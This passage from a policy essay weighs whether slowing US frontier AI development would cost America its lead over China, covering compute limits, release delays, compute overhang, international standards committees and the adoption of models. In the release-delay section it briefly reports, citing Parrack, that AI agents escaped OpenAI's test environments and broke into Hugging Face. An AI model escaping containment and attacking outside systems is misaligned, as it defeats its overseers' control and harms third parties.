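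The size of the starting lead matters at least as much as *a*. Estimates range from under two months to about ten. With *a* at 0.5, a full pause could use up the lead in anywhere from under four months to about twenty.

### Limits on research compute

A government could slow the labs without stopping them by restricting the compute and models they use for research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with a temporary pause, then moving to rules that let training resume. One such rule would make each company spend, say, at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work, with the code and results published. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Their preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential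 catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

The nine-month rule would reduce the lead less than it might seem to. If labs keep new models in-house for about two months, a model that finished training nine months ago has been public for about seven, so it is roughly as good as the best Chinese model today. American researchers would have AI assistants about as good as their Chinese rivals' and more chips to run them on.

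Restrictions on compute are harder to judge. ChinaTalk expects limits on the labs' inputs to remove a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so a lab that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its capability. If the relationship is logarithmic, IFP's figures imply that each halving of compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, but this extrapolates from a single ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or between 3.6 and 7.2 months per halving, so IFP's figure may be too low.

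Whichever figure is right, by this logic American labs stay ahead as long as they have more research compute than Chinese labs. The 70% and 25% minimums would leave only 5% for everything else, including research. If we assume for illustration that a lab now uses half its compute for research, its research compute would fall tenfold. American labs as a group would go from 16 times the Chinese labs' research compute to 1.6 times, a lead of about two months at IFP's rate.

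The comparison looks worse for a single company. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. A tenfold cut would leave it with about a third as much as the Chinese lab, and it would struggle to stay ahead for long. A limit on research compute could preserve most of the lead or erase it, depending on where the government set it.

### Keeping up with part of the compute

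Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in late October 2026, assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the United States can do it without losing too much ground to China. He thinks it can, arguing that its main advantage is having about nine times China's compute, which matters more than a research lead of a few months.

Several American companies share that compute, so the ratio between individual labs is only 3.5. Running 3.5 times as many experiments doesn't produce results 3.5 times as fast, because some research has to happen in sequence. He therefore estimates that the lab with more compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, when both labs have equally capable AI.

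On these figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. Or it could use twice as much compute as the Chinese lab and, by the square-root rule, work about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety and security.

Under the same rule, the loss from a cut grows over time. A lab that halved its research compute would work at about 71% of its former speed and lose 0.29 months of progress every month. After about eleven months, it would have lost more than the 3.25 months that IFP's figures imply for a halving, and the loss would keep growing for as long as the cut lasted.

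There is some reason to doubt that American labs already work nearly twice as fast as Chinese labs. If they did, their lead should have grown steadily since 2023, but Epoch AI found that it rose and fell around an average of seven months. Fast-following could explain this, since a lab that is further behind has more to copy. But then American labs would have to do research faster than Chinese labs to keep their lead, because Chinese labs would also gain from copying. Parrack also expects compute to matter more for research speed as AI takes over more of the work. That would increase the American advantage at full compute, but each cut in compute would also slow American labs more.

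His argument about deployment doesn't depend on research speed. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China across its economy and armed forces. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research and American labs matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment. This follows if China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, because matching half a unit leaves 8.5 against 0.5. If China concentrated its half in one project and four American labs each matched it separately, the United States would still have 14 times as much left.

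RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point with lower figures. It puts the American share of total compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Most of this compute is used for things other than training frontier models. It lets American companies serve more customers and try more approaches, and would still do so if China's best models caught up.

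Parrack also suggests that pacing may slow AI development little or not at all, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lab that lost two months in a year would get no further than one that ran at five-sixths speed all year. This argument is plausible for one company, but the American frontier as a whole probably lost less time, because OpenAI's rivals could keep working while it was stopped.

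### Pooling, smuggling and accidents

The compute advantage could fail to protect the United States in several ways, three of which Parrack raises. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At his 9-to-1 ratio, a leading American lab would have less compute than all of China only if it held less than a ninth of the American total. A lab with a fifth of the total would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China, which leaves much less room for a cut than a ratio of 3.5. To pool its compute, China would also have to take chips from its companies and armed forces, which would widen the American advantage in deployment.

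Export controls might also fail during an American slowdown, and the harm would depend mostly on how long the slowdown lasted. The AI Futures Project forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be behind in 2027 and 2028, without access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would probably still depend partly on smuggling. Failing controls would therefore do less damage in a one-year slowdown than in one that lasted until Chinese factories had caught up. If the American advantage fell from 9-to-1 to 4.5-to-1, the advantage in deployment would halve and the lead would shrink by about three months at IFP's rate.

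Controls were tightening in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that limits on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. A lead that size would last nine months in a full American pause, even if China didn't slow down. But American officials would have to keep the controls tight during the slowdown, and companies that sell chips would have reasons to oppose them.

The United States could also lose its lead by accident. This objection is the hardest to answer because nobody can measure the lead to the nearest month. A government that planned to end a slowdown when one month of lead remained could already be behind. It would need a margin larger than the measurement error. That error can exceed three months, so the margin would take up much of a seven-month lead.

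Parrack thinks that if the two countries ended up roughly level, the United States could still run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That is a reasonable fallback, but it is less reassuring if China has clearly better models, because if one copy of a weaker model misses a security flaw, the other copies may miss it too.

### Delaying release without slowing development

Labs could also keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk treats this separately from pacing because capabilities inside the labs would grow as fast as before. It argues that if learning from American models saves Chinese labs about six months, holding models back for an extra six months would leave them without new models to learn from for roughly that long. The true gap in capabilities would then stay about the same and might even widen.

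The true gap could grow while China seemed to be catching up. Suppose American labs now keep models in-house for two months, and the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best public model, and so nine months behind the best private one. The labs then add six months of testing, which puts the public frontier eight months behind the private one. If Chinese labs didn't slow down at all, they would appear to be one month behind but would still be nine months behind the private frontier. If they continued to make up half of the distance between their own work and the best public model, they would end up four months behind the public frontier and twelve months behind the private one.

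A halt to frontier training would shrink both gaps, because unreleased models would stop improving too. Anyone who tracked only public releases could therefore mistake a delay for a loss of the lead, and a government might cut testing short for no good reason.

Release delays have their own drawbacks. American companies would have older products to sell, though the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. Spies could still steal an unreleased model, and the theft would be worth more if the model's public release were further off. A delay also doesn't address dangers inside the labs. Parrack notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environments, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. A release delay protects the lead by letting internal development continue, which is the dangerous part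 for someone who worries mainly about AI systems building their successors.

### If a few months were decisive

The calculations so far assume that a month of progress is worth about the same whenever it comes. The best argument against an American slowdown is that some months could be worth more than others. If AI systems start to do most of the research on better AI systems, progress could become much faster, and the country that reached that point first could pull away.

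Suppose research by AI goes five times as fast as research today. A country that reaches that point seven months before its rival gains 35 months' worth of progress at today's speed before the rival can start. If a six-month pause has cut its lead to one month, it gains only five months' worth. A gap of a few months, which makes little difference between today's models, could then decide who holds the most powerful technology in the world.

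Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. There are signs that Chinese labs are also moving towards superintelligence. CNAS notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model was its first to assist in its own training. CNAS also warns that Chinese developers lock in gains by distilling each new generation of American models, just as AI may begin to speed up AI research.

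This is a strong reason not to fall behind just before such a threshold, but a weaker reason never to slow down. Situational Awareness also says that every month of lead will matter for safety, because the greatest risk comes when two rivals race so closely that neither dares to be careful. A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take more care. If Chinese developers benefit from each new American model, faster American releases would speed them up too.

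The remaining disagreement is about when to use the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes a "surgical pause" that would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the lead. If China were two years behind, the West could in theory pause for almost two years and use the time to study the most advanced models. Supporters admit that they might not recognise the right moment or know the size of the lead, so they recommend caution about both. Since nobody can precisely measure a lead of seven months, a cautious surgical pause might last only two or three months.

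A pause also makes the theft of a model more damaging. At full speed, American labs would soon overtake a stolen model. During a full pause, it would stay level with the best American models and China could start improving it at once, so a theft on the first day would erase the entire lead. Parrack says the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, but he argues that pacing would give them time to improve their security. This would help only if the government insisted on better security by the start of the slowdown.

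### How a slowdown would end

Chips would keep improving during a pause, and companies would probably keep buying them. When the pause ended, every lab could rush to train a much larger model, making months' worth of gradual progress in one jump. People in the field call the unused capacity a *compute overhang*. According to Astral Codex Ten, this worries people who otherwise favour caution because gradual progress lets researchers find and fix faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. A jump could take them straight to a system unlike any they had studied.

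The logarithmic relationship that limits how much progress a cut in compute would lose also limits the jump when a halt ends. If American labs doubled their stock of chips during a one-year halt, the extra compute would add about three months of progress at IFP's rate. Any methods researchers had worked out in the meantime would add to the jump. The jump would also restore part of the American lead, so a critic who expects it to be very large should expect the United States to lose less ground to China. The safety concern would remain, because even a few months of progress gives less warning when it comes all at once than when it is spread out.

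Relaxing the limits in stages would make a jump less likely. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum shares of compute accordingly. Political pressure could disrupt this plan. In the 2023 debate recounted by Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose argued that pressure to lift a pause as quickly as possible would mount as other countries caught up. By her argument, the United States would end its pause more abruptly the closer China came. She also expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries that hadn't paused, which would mean more of China's speed came from its own research.

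Matthew Barnett had the opposite fear, that a pause might not end. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulation so strict that it nearly stopped the construction of nuclear plants for several decades. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it no longer served a purpose. The pressure Belrose described makes a permanent pause less likely while China is close behind, but it doesn't rule one out. Other countries kept building nuclear plants, and that didn't persuade the United States to resume. Fist and colleagues, who want the government to prepare for pacing, are unsure that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly.

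An expiry date in the law would address much of Barnett's concern. But companies would then know when they could resume training and could buy chips in time, which would make the jump larger.

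## How are international AI standards made, and how much has China shaped them?

Even if a slowdown caused the United States to lose its lead in AI models, China would not automatically get to write the technical standards. In the main international committee on AI, every participating country has one vote, however good its models are. China has become much more active there, but Americans hold the chair and the secretariat.

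The committee is called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 because it is subcommittee 42 of JTC 1, a joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. JTC 1 has 47 national members and more than 500 standards in development, according to its *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Each country takes part through its national standards body. The American body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while China's is part of the government.

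ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 first met in Beijing in 2018. By December 2020 it had published six standards and had 31 participating countries, according to ISO. The committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) reports 32 publications and more than 800 experts by September 2024. It gives the number of participating countries as 40 in one place and 45 in another.

### One standard from proposal to publication

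SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation follows to develop or use AI responsibly. It applies to organisations of any size, and auditors can certify that a company meets it.

Work began in October 2019, when SC 42 met in Tokyo and set up an advisory group on the idea. Members approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and a project plan that October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The current general rules, from ISO/IEC (2026), take a standard through these steps (JTC 1 also has a supplement of its own):

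1. *Proposal.* A national body can propose a standard. So can the secretariat, another committee, certain partner organisations, and the senior management of ISO or IEC. A company has to go through one of these. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline.
2. *Vote on the proposal.* Participating countries normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of the supporters must also nominate experts to do the work.
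3. *Drafting.* Experts write the text in a working group. Their countries appoint them, but they are supposed to act in a personal capacity.
4. *Committee draft.* Countries comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. This can take several drafts.
5. *Enquiry draft.* All the national bodies vote over 12 weeks, including those that don't belong to the committee. Two-thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.
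6. *Final draft.* All members get a last yes-or-no vote, which takes two months according to ISO.

The fourth step ends when the chair decides there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, so opponents who hold out have no veto, though they have a right to be heard and to appeal.

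If 45 countries vote on a proposal, 30 must approve it for the project to start, so 16 can block it. China and the United States would each need votes from 29 other countries to start a project.

The process is slow. Public comments on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 closed on 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub, and the final draft came out that September. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December, just over four years after the Tokyo meeting. Under the current rules, ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, unless it gets an extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 35 months from the approval of its project plan.

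The project plan for ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality for machine learning, was approved at the same meeting in October 2020. The standard came out in July 2024, seven months after the management standard. A six-month halt to frontier training would have lasted about an eighth as long as either standard took.

### ITU, IEEE and IETF

Some other standards bodies give governments more power, and some give them less. ITU's members are states, though companies can join its standards arm, ITU-T, and submit proposals alongside government delegations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an American professional association with about 460,000 members, including individuals and organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership and doesn't decide by vote. Anyone can join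 a mailing list and argue, and a working group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus".

A government that can organise friendly states therefore has the most to gain at the ITU. At the IETF, it has to persuade engineers, many of whom work for the companies that would have to implement the standard.

American companies complain most about ITU-T. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), participants describe Chinese delegates making dozens of weak proposals, often because the Chinese government pays a subsidy for each one. Many companies have stopped attending or stopped following ITU-T's standards. This makes it easier for China to get the standards it wants adopted there, but those standards matter less.

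### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and ITU standards are voluntary. When ISO's members couldn't agree on a single size of shipping container in the 1960s, they published several sizes and let shippers choose. Most chose the 20-foot and 40-foot containers still in use. But a standard can become hard to avoid in four ways.

Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so that they can't use domestic standards to keep out foreign goods. This gives international standards some legal weight, which Sheehan and Feldgoise argue China can exploit by pushing a domestic standard through ITU-T and then imposing it on foreign companies in China as an "international" one.

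Procurement contracts can require a particular standard. Chinese companies that build railways abroad often require the customer to accept Chinese standards, which can leave a country dependent on Chinese suppliers for maintenance, but Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond railways. China has also signed many agreements with other countries to recognise each other's standards, but Chinese experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that these have "no substance".

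A regulator can require companies to follow a standard or treat following it as evidence of compliance, as the European Union does in some areas. Companies can also face informal pressure to follow a standard. China's first national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk is voluntary, but *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns European companies that Chinese customers may soon expect them to meet it. The updates come from SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission that follows standards work in China.

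If the only way to meet a standard is to use a patented method, every manufacturer has to pay the patent's owner. Telecoms companies have earned large revenues this way. A standard for how a company should manage its AI contains much less that can be patented.

### How much has China's participation grown?

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) has the fullest counts, based on more than two decades of annual reports and archived web pages. The table adds one figure from Sheehan and Feldgoise.

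| Measure of Chinese participation | Earlier | Later | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees in which China participates | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) | More than any major Western country | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO secretariats and working-group heads | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) | Third | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO secretariats only | Slightly above 69 (2016) | 69 (2021) | Sixth | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
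| IEC secretariats | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) | Sixth; Germany has 38 and the US 27 | United States Studies Centre |
| Chinese companies' share of annual ITU contributions | 4% (2002) | 55% (2021) | A majority | United States Studies Centre |

China can look dominant or middling depending on the measure. Its leadership posts at ISO grew more than seventeenfold in 25 years, but most of the 373 are for leading working groups, and its count of secretariats, which manage whole committees, fell slightly between 2016 and 2021. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5%, which leaves China with about 11.5%. That is less than you would expect from its share of the world's patents or scientific articles, although Chinese subsidies may inflate those numbers too.

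These counts measure China's participation. A country that sits on a committee hears about new projects early and can comment on drafts, and one that leads a working group has some control over its agenda. But the counts don't show whether China persuaded anyone. Iran added 149 committee positions at ISO between 2017 and 2024, and nobody claims that it now dominates international standard-setting. Committee counts also leave out how many delegates each country sends.

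Delegates' nationality can also be misleading. An American company with offices in London, Frankfurt and Singapore can pay for its employees to sit on several countries' delegations, and Huawei hired experienced Westerners to represent it. When the government pays for each proposal, an increase in proposals is poor evidence of growing influence.

Voting records would be better evidence, but ISO and IEC don't publish them, so the next best source is people who take part in the meetings. Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions about China's role that American organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Some may not have reported problems for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington.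 But companies lose money if a rival rigs a standard, so I would give their lack of alarm more weight than the number of committees China has joined.

### Facial recognition, New IP and 5G

Three episodes come up again and again as proof that China is taking over technical standards.

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Critics objected that few experts on privacy or human rights attend ITU meetings. ITU approved some of the surveillance standards that Chinese companies proposed. These could matter most in developing countries, which sometimes adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the resources to write their own. The standards' effect is hard to judge, because a city that buys Chinese cameras because they are cheap would get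 the same cameras without an ITU standard.

New IP, a proposed set of internet protocols, was more ambitious. In 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry asked ITU to work on it. They said existing protocols would not cope with future uses such as holograms and remote surgery. Opponents feared the new design would make it easier for governments to control who could connect. The IETF told ITU that it saw no need for a wholesale replacement designed from the top down. Western governments objected too, and ITU never adopted the plan. China lost even though the forum was unusually favourable to it and both Huawei and the Chinese government backed the proposal. Supporters later brought parts of the idea back under other names, so the defeat may not be final.

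The 5G case is better evidence of Chinese influence. In 2016 companies in 3GPP, the body that sets mobile broadband standards, had to choose how 5G would correct errors in transmitted data. Huawei backed a family of methods called polar codes, and the American chip designer Qualcomm backed another called LDPC. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings were told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such an instruction would break the rules. 3GPP chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for the control channels, which carry the signals that manage the connection.

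Huawei also became one of the largest owners of 5G patents, which earn it royalties. But the United States, Australia and Britain shut Huawei out of their 5G networks, and its European rivals Ericsson and Nokia sell equipment built to the same standard. Helping to write the standard brought Huawei money and prestige but did not give China control over who could use 5G or what for.

Huawei did well in 5G largely because it was very good at telecoms engineering. Its New IP proposal had political support but hadn't convinced the engineers, and it did badly. This suggests that technical strength matters in standards bodies, which counts against the claim that a pause would have no effect on standards.

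### What are China and the United States doing now?

China treats AI standards as industrial policy. Its national AI standards committee had 280 standards planned in July 2025 and 344 by December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Nine of the documents in progress cover AI agents, including how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. On 29 December 2025, China published three national standards for large language models, covering general requirements, testing and service quality. Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two.

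Most of this work is for the Chinese market. Internationally, the committee says that more than 100 of its experts take part in SC 42, which would be roughly one in eight if the total is still about 800. In November 2024, Americans headed SC 42's working group on data and a Chinese expert headed the one on computational approaches. The other three groups had Canadian, Irish and Japanese heads that year. The Chinese committee says that by December 2025 China led both the data and computational approaches groups.

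Chinese experts have also led six of SC 42's publications, all released by July 2024. That was nearly a fifth of the 32 it had published by that September. But only two of the six are full international standards. The other four are technical specifications or reports, which carry less weight. They cover topics such as how to measure a classifier's accuracy and what kinds of chips run machine learning. One sets out a framework for keeping automated AI systems controllable, which people worried about AI safety might welcome.

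China is leading five more projects. The one most relevant to the political argument is a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to it and also drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They used the international framework for the national standard, but one of them told colleagues that the technical details of the international text were unlikely to suit China without substantial changes. The need for such changes suggests that China can't dictate what SC 42 publishes.

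Chinese officials and companies also don't talk as if China had taken over international AI standard-setting. In April 2026, more than 30 experts and senior figures from companies and research institutes, including Huawei and Alibaba, met in Beijing with officials from three government bodies. According to SESEC, the problem they discussed was that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad were poorly aligned with international standards and bad at adapting to foreign rules. They also discussed work at SC 42, ITU and the IETF, so they are not relying on ITU alone.

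The United States has the stronger formal position in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, an American, as chair until the end of 2027. The chair has no vote and has to set aside national loyalties, but judges whether a draft has reached consensus. Across ISO as a whole, however, the United States has held fewer leadership posts since about 2015 and now participates in fewer committees.

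American policy has mostly left standards to companies. The Biden administration published a national standards strategy in 2023, and its implementation plan of July 2024 called for incentives to take part in standards work. The United States Studies Centre recommended clarifying that companies can claim research tax credits for this work, which American rules did not specify. The Trump administration complained in its 2025 Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for the United States to use its position in standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence, which requires people to attend the meetings.

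### What would a halt to training change?

The rules don't tie a country's influence to the quality of its best model. To start a project in SC 42, the United States needs a proposal, a project leader, experts and enough votes from other countries. It would have all of these during a halt to frontier training. ANSI would still run the secretariat. Engineers who tested earlier models could still write a testing standard, and some might have more time to do so.

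The best reply is that votes come late in the process. Someone first has to draft the standard, and companies at the frontier are usually the first to know what it should say. In 2024 an SC 42 working group was discussing a standard for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a language model into misbehaving. The labs with the newest models employ the people with the most experience of this. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized influence on the final text. Yang Lei, of the Chinese institute that houses the national committee's secretariat, told the December meeting that China had long taken its methods for testing AI from abroad. American practice has therefore shaped Chinese testing without an international vote.

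A recent Chinese failure also suggests that it is hard to write a standard for a technology without knowing what it can do. In April 2026, experts in Beijing reviewed a draft standard for programming different makers' AI chips in a common way. The response was overwhelmingly negative because the draft demanded more than many major chip producers could deliver.

I think this reply is mostly wrong about short pauses but right about long ones. American experts wouldn't forget what they know in six months, and if they spent the pause studying existing models, they would probably produce more of the testing methods that committees need. If the pause lasted well beyond the American lead, Chinese developers would be the first to encounter the problems of more powerful systems, and they could write the first drafts of standards to address them. Americans would then be commenting on Chinese drafts,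 though those drafts would still need the support of two-thirds of the voting countries.

Companies pay for the time and travel of the experts they send to standards meetings, and a company that lost revenue in a pause might see this as an easy expense to cut. The government could cover the cost, which is tiny compared with that of training a frontier model.

So far, though, the country leading in AI has not been the one gaining leadership posts in standards bodies. Between 2012 and 2023, China tripled its leadership posts at ISO while American labs were ahead in AI. The United States lost posts over much of the same period, even though it had not paused AI development.

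## Do the most capable or the most widely used models set the norms?

Both the most capable and the most widely used models can set norms, and a large enough market can set rules without having the leading models. American companies have the most capable models and take more than four-fifths of the revenue. Developers download and adapt Chinese models more than those from any other country. The European Union does not lead on any of these measures, but most of the leading American labs have signed a code of practice based on its AI law.

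Outside the standards committees, a country can influence how the rest of the world uses AI in three ways. Its companies can supply products that other people build on, its government can set conditions for selling in its market, and its diplomats can persuade other governments to accept its norms. A slowdown would affect each differently.

### Who uses whose models?

The answer depends on what you count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of open-weight models and *derivatives*, which are new models made by adapting existing ones. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send work to models from many companies. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimates visits to chatbot websites, and Counterpoint Research's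 *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates revenue.

| Measure | American models | Chinese models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | About 26% | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens handled by OpenRouter's nine busiest models, week to 22 November 2026 | 19 trillion | 111 trillion | Yicai Global |
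| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | About 93% | At most 7% | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| Revenue of the named companies, first quarter of 2026 | 83.5% | 11.6% | Counterpoint Research |

Chinese models lead among developers, and American models lead among chatbot users and in revenue.

Downloads are the weakest evidence. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night keeps raising the total, while a company that runs a model for a million customers may add only one download. The best-known figure, Qwen's three billion downloads, also includes more websites than the figures people compare it with. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2 billion downloads in 2026, Google 418 million and Meta 227 million, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI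 model* (2026).

That is still a big lead, but small models, those with under 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American, did 17 to 20 times better than the benchmark for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of it.

Derivatives are better evidence, because someone chose each model and worked on it. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's own count, which shows a smaller Chinese lead, with 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Researchers also prefer Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among papers that used a single model family, 22% used Qwen and 1.9% used Google's open-weight Gemma.

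OpenRouter usage comes closer to measuring real work. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share of American companies' tokens there at roughly 60%. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its data exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through the big cloud companies. Fortune (2026) reports that in July only 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for any platform that offers open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

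Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of revenue. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) gives estimated costs of $0.04 to $0.50 per task for Chinese models and $2 to $4 for Anthropic's. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens at a tenth of their competitors' price, they would earn only 13% of the revenue.

Revenue estimates for a single company can differ widely. Counterpoint's 0.1% share for ByteDance comes to about $20 million in a quarter, while the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by Expansión, puts the company's annual AI revenue at $4 billion. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently. These differences don't change the overall ranking, because Rhodium's figures for the two American companies are about $40 billion and $65 billion.

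Chinese chatbots can gain and lose market share within months. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share of chatbot visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months. By August it had fallen to 7% or less. Wang and Siler-Evans found the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China, and Chinese models took more than 20% of the market in 11 countries.

### How does a product become a standard?

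A design becomes a de facto standard only if people lose something by departing from it, so a product can have many users without setting a standard.

Interfaces are a good example. When OpenAI began selling access to its models, developers wrote software that sent requests in OpenAI's format. Rivals, including DeepSeek, then accepted the same format so that customers could switch without rewriting their programs. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, spread similarly. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year.

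Both companies were at or near the frontier when they published their formats, which supports the China argument. But a shared format also makes it easier for users to switch away from the company that invented it. OpenAI doesn't gain any control over a Chinese model just because that model accepts requests written for OpenAI's models.

Chinese companies now compete on tools as well as models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Zhipu and Alibaba went from publishing models to building the engineering systems and interfaces around them. In August 2026 DeepSeek released Harness, a framework that lets a model edit code, run tests and fix errors. If enough developers build on it, DeepSeek's design choices could become hard to avoid.

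Models built on an existing model also inherit some of its behaviour. A company that adapts Qwen starts with Qwen's language skills, answer formats and refusals, and will probably keep whatever it has no reason to change. Sometimes developers copy behaviour on purpose. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

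Industry observers cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, conclude that China is now setting standards for open-source AI. Their conclusion overstates how much control an open model gives its developer. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 Flash model on 26 August 2026 and sold access to it through OpenRouter. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports that Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, even though total use rose.

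Zhipu also couldn't make those users follow a new rule, because they can keep running the version they have. OpenAI can change its terms for every customer at once, or cut a customer off. A closed model therefore gives its developer more power than an open model with the same number of users.

Sequoia Capital replies persuasively that companies building on Chinese models need the next version as well as the current one, and will fall behind if Chinese labs stop publishing. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. China could use the threat of restrictions as leverage, although carrying it out would push users towards other suppliers.

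Another worry is that a lead in adoption reinforces itself. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models drives improvements, which bring in more users. The same loop should have kept earlier leaders ahead, but it didn't. Since late 2023, the most popular open models have come first from the French company Mistral, then from Meta and then from Chinese developers. Lambert and Brand found that Europe, the United States and China each in turn accounted for more than half of downloads and derivatives. None of these leads has yet lasted as long as a typical ISO standards project.

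### What is the American export programme for?

The Trump administration wants to make American technology harder to replace. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing, including loans and loan guarantees. The order's stated aim is for other countries to adopt American standards and ways of governing AI along with the technology, and to depend less on America's adversaries.

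The package matters because a customer can replace a model far more easily than a data centre. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level in AI models with the "G7+", a group of rich democracies that includes the United States. It rates the G7+ as dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure and applications, and China as dominant in connected devices. The programme therefore ties American models to chips and cloud services, which have fewer close rivals than the models do.

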